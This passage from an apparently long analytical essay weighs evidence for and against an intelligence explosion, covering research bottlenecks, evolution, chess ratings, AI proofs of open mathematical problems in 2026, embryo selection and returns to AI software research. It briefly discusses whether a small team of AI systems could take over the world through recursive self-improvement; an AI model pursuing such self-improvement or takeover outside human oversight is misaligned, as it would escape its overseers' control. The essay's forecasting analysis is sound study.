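AI researchers could design better experiments and might replace some of them with simulations, but they would still have to wait for the remaining experiments to run. Designing a cancer drug, for example, can involve finding a harmful mutation, working out the structure of the protein it affects, finding a compound that acts on the protein, and testing the compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made the second step much faster, but Benjamin Jones thinks this alone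 does little to speed up drug development.

### How much bottlenecks limit the gain

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, in steps that must be done one after another. If AI does 80 days of the work instantly, the project still takes 20 days. That is five times as fast, and a faster AI couldn't shorten it further.

The share of the work that AI does can matter more than how fast the AI is. If AI does 80 days of a 100-day project ten times as fast as people, the project takes 28 days. Making the AI another ten times faster reduces this to 20.8 days. If the AI instead stays ten times as fast as people but does 90 days of the work, the project takes 19 days.

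Benjamin Jones's 2025 paper generalizes this idea. In his model, the gain from AI depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall research output. He measures this bottleneck effect with a parameter equivalent to the elasticity of substitution, σ.

In his main example, people do half of the research tasks, machines account for a third of research spending, and σ is 0.5. If machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of those tasks, because the rest depend on equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

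The gains are much larger if AI also takes over tasks from people. With infinitely productive machines, automating a quarter of the human tasks makes progress at most 4 times as fast, and automating 90 per cent makes it at most 225 times as fast. For 80 per cent, the same formula gives a limit of about 56 times, compared with 5 times in the 100-day project. The limit is higher because a laboratory in Jones's model can move its whole budget to the remaining tasks, for example by hiring more people, whereas the last 20 days of the 100-day project take just as long however much money is available. Real research includes both kinds of task, so the limit depends on whether extra money can speed up the remaining tasks.

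Jones also asks what it would take to make progress ten times as fast. In his example, AI must take over roughly half of the human tasks before this is possible. If it takes over 60 per cent, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive, but at 80 per cent, ten times would be enough. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has imagined millions of AI geniuses in a data centre, working 10 to 100 times as fast as people. In Jones's example, even these AIs wouldn't speed up a field tenfold if people still had to do most of their current tasks.

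The evidence for such strong bottlenecks is indirect. Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated σ in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below 1 in all of them, and typically about 0.5. But that work compared teams of different people, and machines may combine with people differently. Jones also observes that his computer takes a minute to do a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

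His figures describe only the immediate gain. If problems keep getting harder, the percentage growth rate will fall again as the technology improves. The model also uses a fixed list of tasks, but a more capable researcher might find a method that avoids the slow ones.

Smaller accelerations could still matter a great deal. Jones calculates that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, living standards would rise about 50-fold in 150 years, compared with about 15-fold at the old rate.

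### Human limits, the problems and the physical world

The burden of knowledge, the falling ability of recruits, and any decline in how well people organize research all come from human limits. An estimate of β from human research includes some of these effects, so it probably overstates how quickly problems would get harder for machines. Duplication also comes partly from human limits, since people are slow to share what they know, but any large group working at once would still duplicate some work.

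Easy discoveries run out because of the nature of the problems, so this would affect machines too. But Sunehag points out that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more total work, as work shifts from people to machines and researchers share more of their results. He therefore sets a stricter test for recursive self-improvement, in which each system must be able to make comparable further improvements more efficiently than the one before.

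Physical processes limit how fast experiments can run, and regulation often controls how researchers carry them out. Past data may understate how much these constraints would matter, because slow and expensive human thinking has hidden them. Once thinking becomes fast and cheap, a delay that used to be minor could take up most of a project. Benjamin Jones expects superintelligent AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because almost all of the work in those fields is thinking, but to speed up drug development and particle physics much less. AI research is probably somewhere in between, since much of it is software design but it also needs compute for experiments.

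## What greater intelligence achieves: evolution, chess and mathematics

If each gain in intelligence achieves less than the last, self-improvement will slow even for researchers without human limits. Nobody has observed a mind improving itself over many rounds, so the evidence comes from evolution, chess programs, and AI systems that in 2026 solved mathematical problems people had failed to solve for generations.

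### The evolution of human intelligence

Yudkowsky bases much of his case for an intelligence explosion on human evolution, where he sees no sign of diminishing returns. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so our ancestors became far more capable without a hundredfold increase in brain tissue. The later steps didn't take longer either. Modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus* in about 1.8 million years, less time than *Homo erectus* took to evolve from the ape-like *Australopithecus*.

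He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19 per cent, and further thinking were of little use, natural selection would favour keeping the saving. Brains would then have shrunk as their design improved. They grew instead, so better designs must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. This is good evidence that returns didn't fall sharply, but it doesn't measure them.

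Natural selection has no foresight and doesn't get smarter over time. Yudkowsky reasons that if such a process produced steady gains, minds that use each gain to find the next should produce accelerating gains.

Steady gains don't rule out diminishing returns. As our ancestors came to rely more on their wits, more of their competition probably depended on intelligence, so selection for it grew stronger. If stronger selection produced only steady gains, returns were diminishing, just as they are when ever more researchers produce only steady economic growth.

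Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably intensified, but thinks the mathematics of evolution limits how far returns could have fallen. If a new mutation raises its carriers' fitness by a fraction s, it has about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of N and, if it does, takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3 per cent advantage, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If the benefit of each improvement had fallen this much, evolution would have slowed drastically.

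But s measures reproductive success, not problem-solving ability. Language and tools may have made a small mental advantage more valuable, or people may have preferred clever mates. Each mutation could then have added less intelligence than the last while giving the same reproductive advantage. Yudkowsky concedes that sexual selection could have had this effect. Nobody can measure the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to check whether it happened.

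The evidence is also biased, because nobody exists to study evolution on planets where intelligence never appeared. Suppose many burglars each have two hours to open two locks, one of which takes 10 hours on average and the other 100. Nearly all fail. The few who succeed spend about the same time on each lock, on average, because they had to open both within two hours. Similarly, the evolution of intelligence on Earth may have required very hard steps that we can't identify from how long they took.

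Yudkowsky draws on work by Hanson, and by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, to argue that this bias hardly affects the last stretch of human evolution. If intelligence required several wildly improbable steps, those steps should be spread fairly evenly across the billions of years of life on Earth, so the few million years since *Australopithecus* are too short to contain one. An improbable step may still have occurred much earlier, perhaps between spiders and lizards.

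This doesn't fully deal with the choice of lineage. Chimpanzees have been evolving for just as long since their line split from ours, but have gained far less. Yudkowsky counts this in his favour, because if returns diminished strongly, other species should have nearly caught up, as they have with poison, which millions of species use without any one dominating. But humans may have crossed a threshold that brings a large benefit only once. Language lets people build on one another's discoveries, and much of the gap between people and chimpanzees comes from that accumulation. Yudkowsky replies that it would be odd if a species as young as ours had already passed every such threshold. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much benefit the remaining thresholds would bring.

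Difficulty might also rise differently for engineers than for natural selection. Engineers can plan ahead, which is why they use wheels everywhere while evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a few times. Yudkowsky expects every step towards intelligence to be easier for engineers. He admits that the difficulty could still rise faster for them if the early steps were much easier and the later ones only slightly easier, but considers this unlikely. The record of evolution therefore gives some reason to doubt that returns collapse below the human level, but very little information about what happens above it.

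### Chess ratings

Chess skill can be measured numerically. In a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess ratings to challenge Good's prediction. From the 1980s onwards, the Elo ratings of the best chess programs rose in almost a straight line, although computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially.

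Felten asks what would happen if designing machines were like chess, so that exponential gains in a machine's intelligence brought only linear gains in its ability to design other machines. If the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence grows roughly as T log(T), where T is time, and there is no intelligence explosion. Between year 10 and year 100, intelligence would grow about 20-fold, compared with tenfold under linear growth.

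As with the other chess evidence, the result depends on whether we use ratings or odds. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 50 points. Ten doublings multiply computing power by 1,024, add 500 points and multiply the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 18. If design ability followed the odds, intelligence would grow roughly as T^1.7, which is much faster than Felten's result but still slower than exponential. Using odds therefore weakens Felten's argument but is not enough to support Good's. Neither ratings nor odds measure how quickly a machine could design a better machine.

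Felten also relies on his knowledge of computational complexity theory, which studies how much more a computer can achieve with more resources. He finds it "very plausible" that machine design has diminishing returns like those in chess, but offers no proof. Many results in that field concern the hardest cases of a problem, while an engineer only needs to find a design that works better.

A chess match also shows how far having more people can make up for less ability. In 1999 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played a team of more than 50,000 people over the internet. About 5,000 of them voted on a typical move, and several strong young players advised them. The team played far better than its best individual members, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that groups of people combine their thinking poorly, and notes that AI systems could copy the best player's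 skill to every member. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the evidence considerably.

### The cost of each step in AI capability

AI systems show a pattern like the one in chess. On a typical test, their success rate rises from below 10 per cent to above 90 per cent as *effective compute* grows about tenfold, though some tests need only a threefold increase and others a hundredfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The rise is symmetrical when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute, so many people treat the logarithm as the natural scale for capability.

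On that scale, each equal step requires ten times as much effective compute as the one before. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, which is enough for one step a year. If it doubled only every two years, a step would take between six and seven years.

Human intelligence tests allow a very rough conversion from effective compute to IQ. The share of people who answer a typical question correctly rises from 10 to 90 per cent over about 50 IQ points, which suggests that tenfold more effective compute adds about 50 points. The true figure could easily be 25 or 100. At 50, going from an IQ of 100 to one of 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases, probably more than better chips and algorithms and more electricity could supply. IQ has no established meaning that far beyond the human range, so this estimate is more useful as a warning against casual talk of enormous IQs than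 as a forecast.

A more intelligent system also takes more computing power to run. Under a common rule for training, a developer with ten times the computing power trains a model about three times as large on about three times as much data. The same chips can then run only about a third as many copies. If λ is 0.5, losing two-thirds of the copies would slow research by about 42 per cent, and the better system would have to more than offset that loss to speed research up.

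Critics doubt that the shape of these curves means much. Test designers choose a range of difficulties, and nobody publishes a new test that AI systems already pass. Scores will therefore rise and level off however quickly AI improves. The value of an improvement also varies by task. Some problems are practically impossible below a certain level of ability, and the first system to reach that level may make many discoveries easily.

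Self-improvement depends on how much each step in capability speeds up research. Suppose computing power stays fixed and algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold, raising capability by one step. If that step makes research three times as fast and β is 0.4, growing difficulty divides that gain by 2.5, so percentage growth speeds up slightly. If β is 0.6, difficulty divides the gain by 4, and percentage growth slows. Logarithmic scaling is therefore compatible with either outcome, and it doesn't show how much a step speeds up research.

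### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics allows a more direct test of whether problems that have resisted generations of people also resist a more able solver. In 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic settled many of them, including these:

| Problem | Subject | Open since | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | How many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart | 1946 | Disproved in May |
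| Jacobian conjecture | When a system of polynomials can be reversed | 1939 | Disproved by July |
| Unique Games Conjecture | How hard it is to find nearly optimal solutions | 2002 | Proved in October |
| Riemann hypothesis | How the prime numbers are distributed | 1859 | Proved in November |
| VP ≠ VNP | Whether one formula for a grid of numbers is much harder to compute than another | Late 1970s | Proved in November |

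Successes alone can mislead, since a company could try thousands of problems and announce only the few that suited its system. OpenAI's release of 6 October is unusually informative because the company also published the number of attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372, or 9 per cent. OpenAI described 63 per cent of those 372 as fully solved, which is about 6 per cent of all those attempted. Another 27 per cent of the released results were solutions to special cases. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

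More than nine-tenths of the problems therefore produced no published result. But each attempt took little effort. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, writes that most results each came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each published result cost about 11 times that estimate, still far less than a year of a mathematician's time. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on computing for its earlier work on the Navier–Stokes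 equations.

A single strange case is enough to disprove a general claim, and the Jacobian result was a counterexample of this kind. But only 78 of the 372 October results were counterexamples, and most of the others were general proofs, so AI also doesn't seem to be good mainly at finding counterexamples.

The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence, because people had singled it out in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky, who accepts that one could previously have asked whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He thinks this result is different because the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people most often named as a warning sign. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected a proof in about 2035, and as recently as July they had expected it in the 2040s. But people had named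 other problems in advance too, and the most important question in computer science, whether P equals NP, remains open.

The proof also followed quickly from a partial result. The hypothesis states that all the important zeros of a function that encodes the primes have a real part of exactly ½. One of the October papers proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously been unable to exclude any strip of fixed width. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls citing this advance the night before the announcement as a reason not to assume that a full proof was years away. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked with the company's AI, Claude, dates the full result to 16 November, less than six weeks after the October release. In this case, one discovery seems to have made the next easier, at least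 for solvers able to use it.

It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to greater intelligence. Alpöge chose the general direction and found a simpler setting to start from, and says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that he hasn't disclosed how much computing power they used. Some of the problems may also have been already close to being solved. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own as rumours of the AI proof spread.

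Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, 23 November. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that both proofs concern the permanent, a quantity computed from a square grid of numbers, and show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it must eventually outgrow every fixed power of the grid's size. The lower limits they establish are still far below the roughly 2^n steps that the best known method takes for an n-by-n grid, so much of the question is still open. The two companies also spent part of their effort on the same problem.

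These results are strong evidence against the idea that long-unsolved problems are close to the limit of what any mind could solve. Many of these problems were much easier for a machine than for people. Generations of mathematicians had already solved the ones that people could solve, so the fact that the rest were still unsolved was a poor guide to how hard they would be for a machine.

They don't give a value for β. To estimate it, researchers would have to track how much effort successive advances take, for example by giving each new system the same large set of problems and the same amount of computing power. If the problems changed, a lower success rate could just mean that the new ones were harder.

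Some problems will stay hard however intelligent the solver is. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the Unique Games result implies that, for many optimization problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can do this in every case. A more intelligent solver may still do well on the cases that matter in practice.

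### Why mathematics is a favourable case

A mathematician can check a proof without testing it on the world. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Specialists certified it the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code stated the hypothesis correctly, ran without errors and proved that exact statement, and that the proof passed several separate checkers. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records one of these checkers verifying the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

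Unreliable solvers are much more useful when their answers are easy to check. If an AI system has a 5 per cent chance of proving a theorem, and its attempts are independent, 50 attempts give it a 92 per cent chance of at least one correct proof. A checker then discards the failures. Without one, someone would have to find the correct proof among dozens of wrong ones, which used to be a serious obstacle. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and almost all are wrong. In drug research, by contrast, finding out which of 50 candidates works could require 50 clinical trials.

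A correct proof may still be hard for people to use. Aaronson wrote the day after the October release that apparently almost none of the proofs was yet understood by any human. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years and found much of the paper unclear. This difficulty may matter less for AI researchers, since four other papers in the same release already cited the partial Riemann result.

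Mathematics also needs no physical experiments. For other fields, Yudkowsky suggests checking whether a laboratory closes at night so that its staff can sleep. If it does, it is probably limited more by brains than by equipment. Most laboratories do close, so he concludes that faster thinking would help in most fields, at least until equipment became the limit.

After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Many parts of AI research do have clear tests, such as whether a program runs faster or a model makes fewer errors. But testing a new training method can require a large training run, so 50 attempts may need 50 times as much computing power as one. The mathematical results are therefore strong evidence that AI will be very good at the parts of AI research that consist of reasoning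 and quick checks, but much weaker evidence that it will be very good at the parts that depend on long experiments.

### Where more intelligence may not help

The economist Noah Smith considers a more general limit in a 2026 essay on his blog, Noahpinion. Writing soon after the Jacobian result, he accepts that machines are now smarter than people in many ways, but notes that employment has barely changed and productivity growth is decent but unremarkable. One explanation is that regulation and other bottlenecks have slowed the effects. A more radical one is that intelligence has diminishing returns.

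Smith cites Chollet, who now compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, which has a natural limit. Others compare it to building a tower that can always grow taller. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people are already near the limit in many real-world tasks because the outcomes are partly random. For example, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections. The writer Clifford Sosin adds that better reasoning can fill the gaps between known facts but can't produce new facts.

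Chaotic systems make the problem worse, because tiny measurement errors grow rapidly and no amount of intelligence can recover information that the measurements don't contain. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring today's conditions a thousand times as precisely extends the useful forecast by only about ten days.

This is a convincing account of some tasks, but weak evidence for a general ceiling near the human level. The economy could look much the same because companies take time to change how they work. Chollet's comparison also assumes that people are already close to the limit, which is the point in dispute. The proofs of October and November came after Smith's essay and count against a nearby ceiling in mathematics, though mathematics has neither noisy data nor chaos. Sosin's point about new facts applies at least in part to improving an AI system, which requires learning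 from experiments but not forecasting elections.

Smith says the ceiling may exist but thinks AI could greatly raise productivity even if it does, partly because companies can keep adding AI workers. AI may also find what he calls "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but reliable enough to use. Language seems to be an example. And AI could learn practical skills that no single employee knows in full. His example is the German company Zeiss, whose staff can't fully explain how they make such precise mirrors. Those mirrors go into the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, so learning such skills faster could speed up progress in AI hardware without any system being much cleverer than a person.

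## Efforts to augment human intelligence

People tried to raise their own intelligence long before AI systems began helping with AI research. If gains in intelligence make further gains much easier, these earlier efforts might already show some sign of it. The efforts fall roughly into attempts to give people better tools for thinking and attempts to improve the brain itself.

### Engelbart's tools for building tools

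The engineer Douglas Engelbart had one of the most ambitious plans for augmenting intelligence with tools. In a 1962 paper quoted by Nielsen (2015), he defined augmenting human intellect as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", understand it and solve it. He wanted a way of working that combined people's hunches with better concepts, notation and computers, rather than a set of isolated tricks. His team would build computer tools and use them in its own work, so that it could build the next ones faster.

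In December 1968 the team demonstrated its work to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. According to *A Difficult, Unforgettable Idea* in Communications of the ACM, the demonstration was the world debut of the computer mouse and also introduced email, videoconferencing and hypertext.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a 2008 blog exchange in which Hanson asks why Engelbart's team didn't advance much faster than everyone else. He first imagines a company called UberTool, which finds a set of tools that are useful for improving one another and keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. In "Engelbart as UberTool?", he argues that Engelbart came closer to this plan than anyone else he knows of. Engelbart saw before almost anyone that computer tools could improve one another, knew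 in detail what they would look like, and led a skilled team for years. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools don't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving them.

Hanson doubts that a few more key insights would have helped Engelbart, even if he had travelled forward in time to see modern software. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson then asks why anyone should expect a small team of AI systems to take over the world if UberTool couldn't.

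Yudkowsky replied in a post called "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Engelbart*, he accepted that the mouse made people more productive, but said it didn't make them much better at finding further ways to become more productive. Suppose that typing, filing and looking things up took a fifth of the team's time. Tools that made all of this instant would let the team work 25 per cent faster. Such tools couldn't speed up the work any further, because the engineers would still think at the old speed.

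This is a good explanation of why Engelbart's team didn't take off, and it makes the team's example weak evidence about AI systems that can do the thinking themselves. Hanson's point about small insights is harder to dismiss. An AI laboratory could have many copies of a system both build and use its tools, but some of those insights might come only from customers with different problems.

The case also covers only one team. Engelbart's ideas eventually spread through the computer industry, which now designs its chips on computers, so the feedback he wanted did happen on a larger scale, but slowly. Engelbart and Ruilifson (1999), in *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence*, were still presenting the programme thirty years after the demonstration, and the speaker who introduced them said the industry hadn't yet worked out how to use some of the original ideas. The feedback was also too weak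 to keep chip research as productive as before, since research effort had to grow 18-fold to keep Moore's law going.

### Nutrition, schooling, drugs and implants

Hanson thinks more generally that easy improvements run out. In his post about UberTool, he wrote that "storms of mutual improvement usually run out quickly", and that at most three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He was writing about tools that improve one another, not about methods of raising intelligence, and he didn't support the claim with a count of the storms that ran out. The exceptions also matter, because the dispute is about whether AI would be another.

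Nutrition fits his view well. Severe iodine deficiency in early life lowers IQ by about 12.5 points on average. Iodized salt prevents the deficiency for a few cents per person a year, but extra iodine doesn't raise the intelligence of people who already get enough.

In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points. But each extra year delays the start of a researcher's career, so people can't add years of study indefinitely.

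Drugs have smaller effects. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues combined trials of stimulants in healthy adults. They found that modafinil improved performance on cognitive tests by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by 0.21. These gains would equal about two and three points on an IQ scale. The researchers found no clear benefit from amphetamine.

Brain-computer interfaces have mainly helped people regain abilities they had lost. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had used brain implants to produce 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. According to *SRG 4*, a guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubts that such devices will produce superhuman intelligence, partly because of the health risks. He also argues that sending more information into the brain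 would do little to speed up thinking, because the brain would still have to make sense of it.

The largest recorded rise in test scores had no single cause. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, which would be about 20 points over 70 years, yet research productivity fell steeply over the same period. Researchers disagree about how much of the rise was a real gain in problem-solving ability, so it is only weak evidence about what more intelligent people would achieve. But it shows no sign that earlier gains led to further ones.

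### Choosing among embryos

Genetic selection could produce larger gains. During in vitro fertilization (IVF), doctors fertilize several eggs and choose which embryo to transfer to the womb. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom considered what would happen if parents could choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence.

The possible gain depends on how much embryos from the same parents differ. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points in the population, or a variance of 225. If genes account for half of this, the genetic variance is 112.5. About half of that, 56.25, occurs between children of the same parents, which gives a standard deviation of 7.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports that Shulman and Bostrom used this figure to simulate 10 million couples and found that choosing the best of ten embryos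 gained 11.5 points over choosing at random.

The same result follows from a short formula:

gain = expected highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution × 7.5

| Embryos | Expected highest draw | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

Choosing the best of ten embryos brings a gain of 11.5 IQ points. Having another 90 to choose from adds 7.3 points, and another 900 after that adds only 5.5. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* explains that after ten embryos, the next one has roughly a 1 in 10 chance of being the best so far. After 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 1,000, and any improvement will probably be smaller.

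These figures also assume perfect prediction of each embryo's genetic potential. In practice, a predictor combines thousands of small genetic differences into one score. If it explains a share v of the variation in IQ, and works equally well within families, the predicted spread among embryos is 15 × √(v/2) points. When v is 0.5, the spread is the 7.5 points given above. Because of the square root, a predictor has to explain four times as much of the variation to double the gain.

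### What current predictors can do

*Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* finds that a score built from academic data explains 12 per cent of the variation in general ability at age 25. The formula would then give a gain of about 5.7 points from ten embryos, which is probably too high because the study compared people from different families. Parents' genes also affect the home they provide, which helps a score predict differences between families but not between embryos with the same parents.

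Companies report better predictors and already sell them. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* describes a model that the American company Nucleus released in September 2026. Nucleus tested it on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry and found that it explained about 19 per cent of the variation in intelligence within families. The company advertises a 14.3-point gap between the highest and lowest predictions among ten embryos, but the top embryo's expected advantage over an average one is about 7.2 points, close to the formula's estimate.

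This is more than some geneticists thought possible. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* put the limit for this type of predictor at 14 per cent of the variation, or a gain of about 6 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure intelligence. Large genetic studies often use tests that take only a few minutes, so luck affects the scores. If 60 per cent of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences in ability, a predictor that explains 14 per cent of the variation in scores explains about 23 per cent of the variation in ability.

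These gains are all calculations, since nobody has followed children born after this kind of selection to see how intelligent they become. In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog concluded that Nucleus hadn't shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine says the evidence is too weak for clinics to offer such screening. Porneso (2026) notes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that scientists are divided.

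Most IVF patients also have fewer than ten embryos to choose from. The median is about five, and the best embryo may not survive freezing or lead to a birth. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that choosing among ten embryos with the best predictor of 2016 could in theory gain about 3 IQ points, but only 0.4 to 0.7 points for real groups of patients. Today's predictors are better, but having few embryos and losing some of them would still remove much of the gain.

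### Selecting over several generations

Selection can achieve much more if it happens repeatedly. In *iterated embryo selection*, a laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, and combine these to make new embryos. It would repeat the process, and only embryos from the final round would become children. Shulman and Bostrom suggested that each round might take six months or less.

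Suppose a laboratory makes ten embryos from each of 16 unrelated couples and keeps the best embryo from each set. It pairs those 16 embryos to make eight new sets of ten, then repeats the process to make four sets, then two, then one. If prediction is perfect and the spread within sets doesn't change, each round adds 11.5 IQ points, so five rounds add about 58 points using 310 embryos. Choosing the best of 310 embryos from one couple would add only about 22. Gaining 58 points in a single round would take roughly a hundred trillion embryos.

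Repeated selection works better than a single larger round because each round creates new combinations of genes around a higher average. A larger single round only searches further into the tail of the old distribution. The diminishing returns therefore come partly from the search method, not only from the problem.

The method only partly escapes the limit. It can't add useful genes that none of the donors had, and the spread shrinks as the best variants become common. A predictor based on ordinary people may also work poorly on embryos whose genes are far outside the normal range, and nobody knows how healthy such children would be. The final child in the example would get only about 3 per cent of its DNA from each of the 32 donors, which might mean that few parents would want to use the method. The greatest obstacle is that laboratories would need to reliably turn human stem cells into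 healthy sperm and eggs in every round.

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that ordinary embryo selection might have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, whereas sperm and eggs made from stem cells could allow very large changes. Their estimates of how much selection could raise intelligence don't show that more intelligent people would find the next improvement more easily.

### Why the human loop is slow

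If every couple used Nucleus's predictor to choose among ten embryos, with no losses, and their children did the same, average IQ would rise by about 7.2 points per generation. With 30 years between generations, that is 2.4 points a decade, slightly slower than the rise in test scores during the twentieth century.

A small rise in average IQ can greatly increase the number of people with very high IQs. If the average rose from 100 to 107.2, the share of people above 145 would rise more than fourfold. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives about 10 per cent as the likely upper limit on the share of Americans who would ever use IVF to select embryos for intelligence. At that level of use, the number of people above 145 would rise by only about a third. For comparison, Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the total number of American researchers grew sixfold between 1960 and 2017.

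Few people with augmented intelligence would go on to improve augmentation itself. Only 1.4 per cent of the American labour force works in research, and a tiny fraction of those researchers study the genetics of intelligence or human reproduction. Augmented people who entered these fields would still need genetic data from many more people, and they would have to wait for children to grow up before they could check the results. A child born in 2027 would probably not begin a research career until about 2050. Each generation of human augmentation would therefore take decades, compared with months for training a new AI system.

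Gains in human intelligence are also hard to spread. Parents who choose an embryo affect one child, and another family has to repeat the process. An AI developer can copy an improved system to every suitable chip it owns and assign most of the copies to AI research. The lack of runaway growth in human intelligence is weak evidence that machines would fail to achieve it, because people have made only small gains, passed them on slowly, and used very little of the extra ability to look for more.

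Iterated selection would make the gains larger, but the children would still take years to grow up. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) suggested that, apart from running copies of human brains on computers, iterated selection might be the only form of human augmentation powerful enough to substantially change how safely people develop AI. MIRI couldn't tell whether it would make development safer or less safe, since more intelligent people might be wiser about AI but might also build it sooner.

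## Estimated returns to research on AI software

Efforts to augment people have produced little evidence about how one gain in intelligence affects the next. There is more evidence for AI software, because researchers have measured how quickly it improved and, roughly, how much work that took. They use these measurements to estimate r, the returns to software research. If AI systems did all the research, progress would speed up only if r were above 1. Most central estimates are somewhat above 1, but they rest on little data and may be far too high if research also needs more and more computing power.

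### Calculating r from past progress

If algorithmic efficiency and research input have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Steady progress means that the growth in research input has exactly offset the growing difficulty, so this calculation gives the ratio λ/β without separate values for λ and β.

Tadepalli provides a recent example. He estimates that the computing power AI needs for a fixed level of performance has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which is 1.33 doublings of efficiency. The staff of leading AI laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year, which is 1.24 doublings. This gives:

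r = 1.33 ÷ 1.24 ≈ 1.07

Each doubling of research input therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. If AI systems did the research, that gain would be just enough to make progress speed up.

A small error in the estimate of efficiency growth would reverse this conclusion. If efficiency had improved 2.3-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, r would be 0.97. Tadepalli's 95 per cent range for r is wide, from 0.45 to 2.52, mostly because estimates of efficiency growth differ so much.

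### Estimates from different kinds of software

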